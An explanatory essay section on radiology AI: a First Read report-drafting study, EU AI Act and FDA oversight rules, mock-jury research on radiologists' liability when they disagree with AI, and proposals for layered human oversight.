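In late November 2026, Aidoc released results for First Read, its still unapproved report-drafting program. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had started from an AI draft, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). They rated each report and noted discrepancies likely to matter to the patient.

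| Reports with a clinically important discrepancy | With First Read | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% |

These are relative reductions of 45% and 31%, or about 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. If these results hold up, they suggest that radiologists working from drafts can produce better reports, even though the drafts often contain errors. The blind review is a strength because the specialists could not knowingly favour the product.

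The company that hopes to sell First Read announced the study and called it preliminary. In the announcement, it did not explain how cases came to be read with or without First Read. If radiologists chose when to use it, as they did in PRAIM, they may have used it more for easy cases, whose reports would have contained fewer errors anyway. A discrepancy also means only that another radiologist disagreed with the report, which does not prove the report was wrong.

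The quality of a final report doesn't show whether the radiologist overrode the AI's draft before signing it. A good report may come from a correct draft that the radiologist left unchanged, or from a flawed one in which the radiologist removed an invented finding and added a missed one. To measure the radiologist's contribution, Aidoc would have to publish the errors in the original drafts, the share that radiologists corrected, and any errors they introduced by changing correct text.

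## Legal duties and blame when radiologist and AI disagree

When a radiologist rejects an AI's finding, the hospital's records may show both the finding and the rejection. If the patient did have the disease, a lawyer can use those records to argue that the radiologist ignored a correct warning. Regulators decide what AI makers and hospitals must do to let radiologists overrule the AI, while courts decide who is liable if a radiologist overrules it wrongly and the patient is harmed.

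### What the EU requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI medical devices if they need an outside body's assessment before sale. The maker must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected performance
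- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The maker can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, it might provide a button for rejecting a mark and leave the hospital to train the staff. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think normal use creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and notify the maker and the authorities.

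Under these rules, radiologists must be able to learn how the AI fails and to override it, but Article 14 does not mention the third co-piloting skill, redirecting the AI by giving it new input on a case. A product that accepts no clicks or corrections could therefore comply.

The rules on automation bias may achieve little, because a manufacturer can make radiologists aware of the bias without reducing it. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, a video about the pitfalls of medical AI did not significantly change radiologists' errors. Article 14 sets no minimum share of AI errors that overseers must catch. It also doesn't require a second reader. Its rule that two people must verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition.

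### The new date for medical devices

Hospitals will not have these protections until 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk requirements begin to apply to AI in medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set that date when it amended the Act in July. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

Even then, many older products will be exempt, because the rules will cover a system already on the market on that date only after a significant change to its design. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the maker can also keep selling new copies of the same model. In 2030, a private clinic could therefore install a mammography program that has not changed since 2027, and Article 14 would not apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply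 by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include systems in some public hospitals.

The requirements could still be weakened before they apply. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit individual requirements where the rules for medical devices already give equivalent protection. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the Omnibus passed, describes a separate proposal from the Commission's health department to take AI medical devices out of the high-risk category. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the Omnibus kept them in that category.

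The AI Act's general duty to train staff already applies, but the Omnibus softened it. Makers and hospitals previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, and Cuatrecasas notes that the new wording does not require any particular person to reach a specific level. A hospital could probably meet this duty with a general AI course that does not cover the kinds of errors made by the product its radiologists use.

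Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reports that the EU has certified Vara, whose software radiologists used in PRAIM, to issue reports on clearly normal screening mammograms that no radiologist reads. Oversight of those cases has to come from monitoring many of them together. Article 14 partly allows this, because the measures it requires depend on how autonomous the system is. But Constantin notes that Vara's headline study tested a different way of using the software.

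### The US position

In the United States, oversight depends mainly on what the FDA allows each product to do. Most cleared imaging tools mark, measure, score or prioritise, and leave the diagnosis to a physician. Makers usually bring these tools to market through the 510(k) process, in which they show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

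In October 2025, a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of detection, diagnosis and triage software from this review under certain conditions. One of its arguments was that radiologists readily notice product changes that could affect safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, replying that it may not be clear whether the AI's output is right for a particular patient until after that output has contributed to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one.

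The FDA also doubted whether it could rely on the makers. For every device it cleared under one product code over several years, it had put the application on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those makers already had a similar product on the market. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency doubted whether monitoring after sale could replace review beforehand.

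The FDA kept image analysis under its control in January 2026 too, when it revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. US law exempts such software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The first, according to the FDA's slides on the guidance, is that the maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. The American College of Radiology says that online services that interpret images for consumers generally fall under FDA control as well.

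Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the revision could lead to wider use of text-only language models in radiology. In the Seoul experiment, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions. A product built that way could pass the first criterion, though it would still have to meet the other three. A product that worked from the images, as GPT-4o did, would fail the first criterion.

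### How mock jurors assign blame

In a US malpractice case, a jury can decide who is to blame when a patient's disease goes unreported, even if the FDA has cleared the AI. Bernstein and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They split participants into five groups that differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had also missed the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table uses figures from AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI.

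| Share who held the radiologist liable | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In both rows the radiologist missed the same disease, so the AI's answer alone accounts for the difference. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the groups and the two diseases, each percentage comes from about 130 people. The 23-percentage-point gap for the brain bleed could then plausibly be between about 12 and 34 points.

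The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because an AI's correct flag is some evidence that the abnormality was visible. It is weaker evidence that a careful person would have seen it, because people and software often miss different cancers, as the mammography comparisons show.

Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, reducing the share who held the radiologist liable from 72.9% to 48.8%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that jurors judged less harshly when told the AI's error rates.

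This defence would probably work best for products with many false alarms. In the earlier screening example, 92% of alarms were false, compared with only about 22% for the aneurysm program at Northwell Health. A radiologist who rejected a correct alert from the Northwell program would have a weaker excuse, and jurors might even judge them more harshly after hearing how reliable the program was.

How the radiologist worked also affected the verdict. In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein and colleagues in *Nature Health*, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The final report was equally wrong in both cases, but jurors apparently took the second review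 as a sign of care.

Legal protection may therefore be another reason for radiologists to read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer. Reading twice takes time, though, as Chen and colleagues' prostate experiment showed. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading also reduces blame when the AI has missed the abnormality.

Written scenarios are only a rough guide to real trials, where jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Attitudes may change too. Bernstein told Penn State that people's views of AI, and of human liability when doctors use it, are evolving quickly.

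### The incentive to agree with the AI

A radiologist who rejects a correct flag may face a lawsuit in which the AI's output is evidence for the patient. If the radiologist accepts a false flag, the patient usually has an unnecessary test, and a lawsuit is much less likely. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

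Fear of blame could lead radiologists to order follow-up at a lower probability of disease. The median radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment treated a missed finding as twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies ordering follow-up when the probability of disease exceeds one in three. Suppose fear of blame makes a miss seem worse by the same proportion that mock jurors' verdicts against the radiologist rose in the brain bleed case, from 50.0% to 72.9%. A miss would then seem 2.9 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold would fall to about 26%. A radiologist who puts the probability at 30% after seeing the AI's flag would now order follow-up on the same medical evidence.

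When the AI marks nothing, legal caution could instead make radiologists report less, though it normally makes doctors order more tests. A radiologist who sees a doubtful shadow on an unmarked scan can dismiss it knowing that, if it proves to be cancer, the AI will have missed it too. Radiology Business quotes an opinion that several biases are "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI".

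The mock-jury experiments support only part of this argument. In every scenario the radiologist had missed a disease, so the experiments can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false positive from the AI and harmed the patient, for example through an unnecessary biopsy with complications.

They also didn't measure how radiologists read scans. The closest evidence is from the Rhode Island experiment, in which radiologists followed false alarms slightly more often when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. We would expect this if radiologists were responding to the incentive to agree, but the difference amounts to only a few readings.

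Any such pressure is not overwhelming, at least in Sweden, where radiologists in the MASAI trial rejected about three-fifths of the AI's strongest warnings.

### Could the radiologist have caught the error?

Critics of human oversight argue that it leaves people to take the blame for errors they could not realistically have caught. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They say an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it. Radiologists who sign the report have the control but often lack the understanding, because some AI errors leave no sign in the image and few physicians have had much training on AI. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that people treat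 human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

This arrangement may also be convenient for hospitals and AI makers, because they have less reason to pay for monitoring or fix a misleading display if the radiologist is always responsible for the final answer.

But Gaube and colleagues also describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the median reader found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, even with its output on the screen. A radiologist who was not responsible for cancers the AI missed would have less reason to look for them. The patient also needs someone who can explain the decision and correct it, which is similar to Sellen and Horvitz's reason for keeping a human in command.

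The same result weakens the case for blaming an individual radiologist. If experienced readers typically miss about six in ten of the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked, missing one is not in itself a sign of carelessness. It is harder to call blame unfair when the AI marked the abnormality and the radiologist looked at the mark and dismissed it, because that radiologist at least had a chance to catch the disease. Mock jurors made a similar distinction, although half still blamed the radiologist for a brain bleed that the AI had also missed.

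It would be fairer to make whoever can find each kind of error responsible for it. Gaube and colleagues propose several layers of oversight, using AI that looks for bleeding on head CT scans as an example. The radiologist corrects individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for drift in the AI's performance. A radiologist should notice when a draft report puts a nodule in the wrong lung. Safety officers should notice a gradual loss of sensitivity after the hospital replaces a scanner, because they can compare results across thousands of patients.

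Courts would still have to decide whether a careful radiologist should have reported a particular abnormality. Anyone who already knows the diagnosis and has seen the AI's mark will find the abnormality easier to see. A better test would mix the scan with others and show it to several radiologists who know neither the outcome nor the test's purpose. They would also need to see the same AI output as the original radiologist, because it can change what readers find. That output may no longer exist. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but an interval cancer can appear up to two years after a normal screening result.
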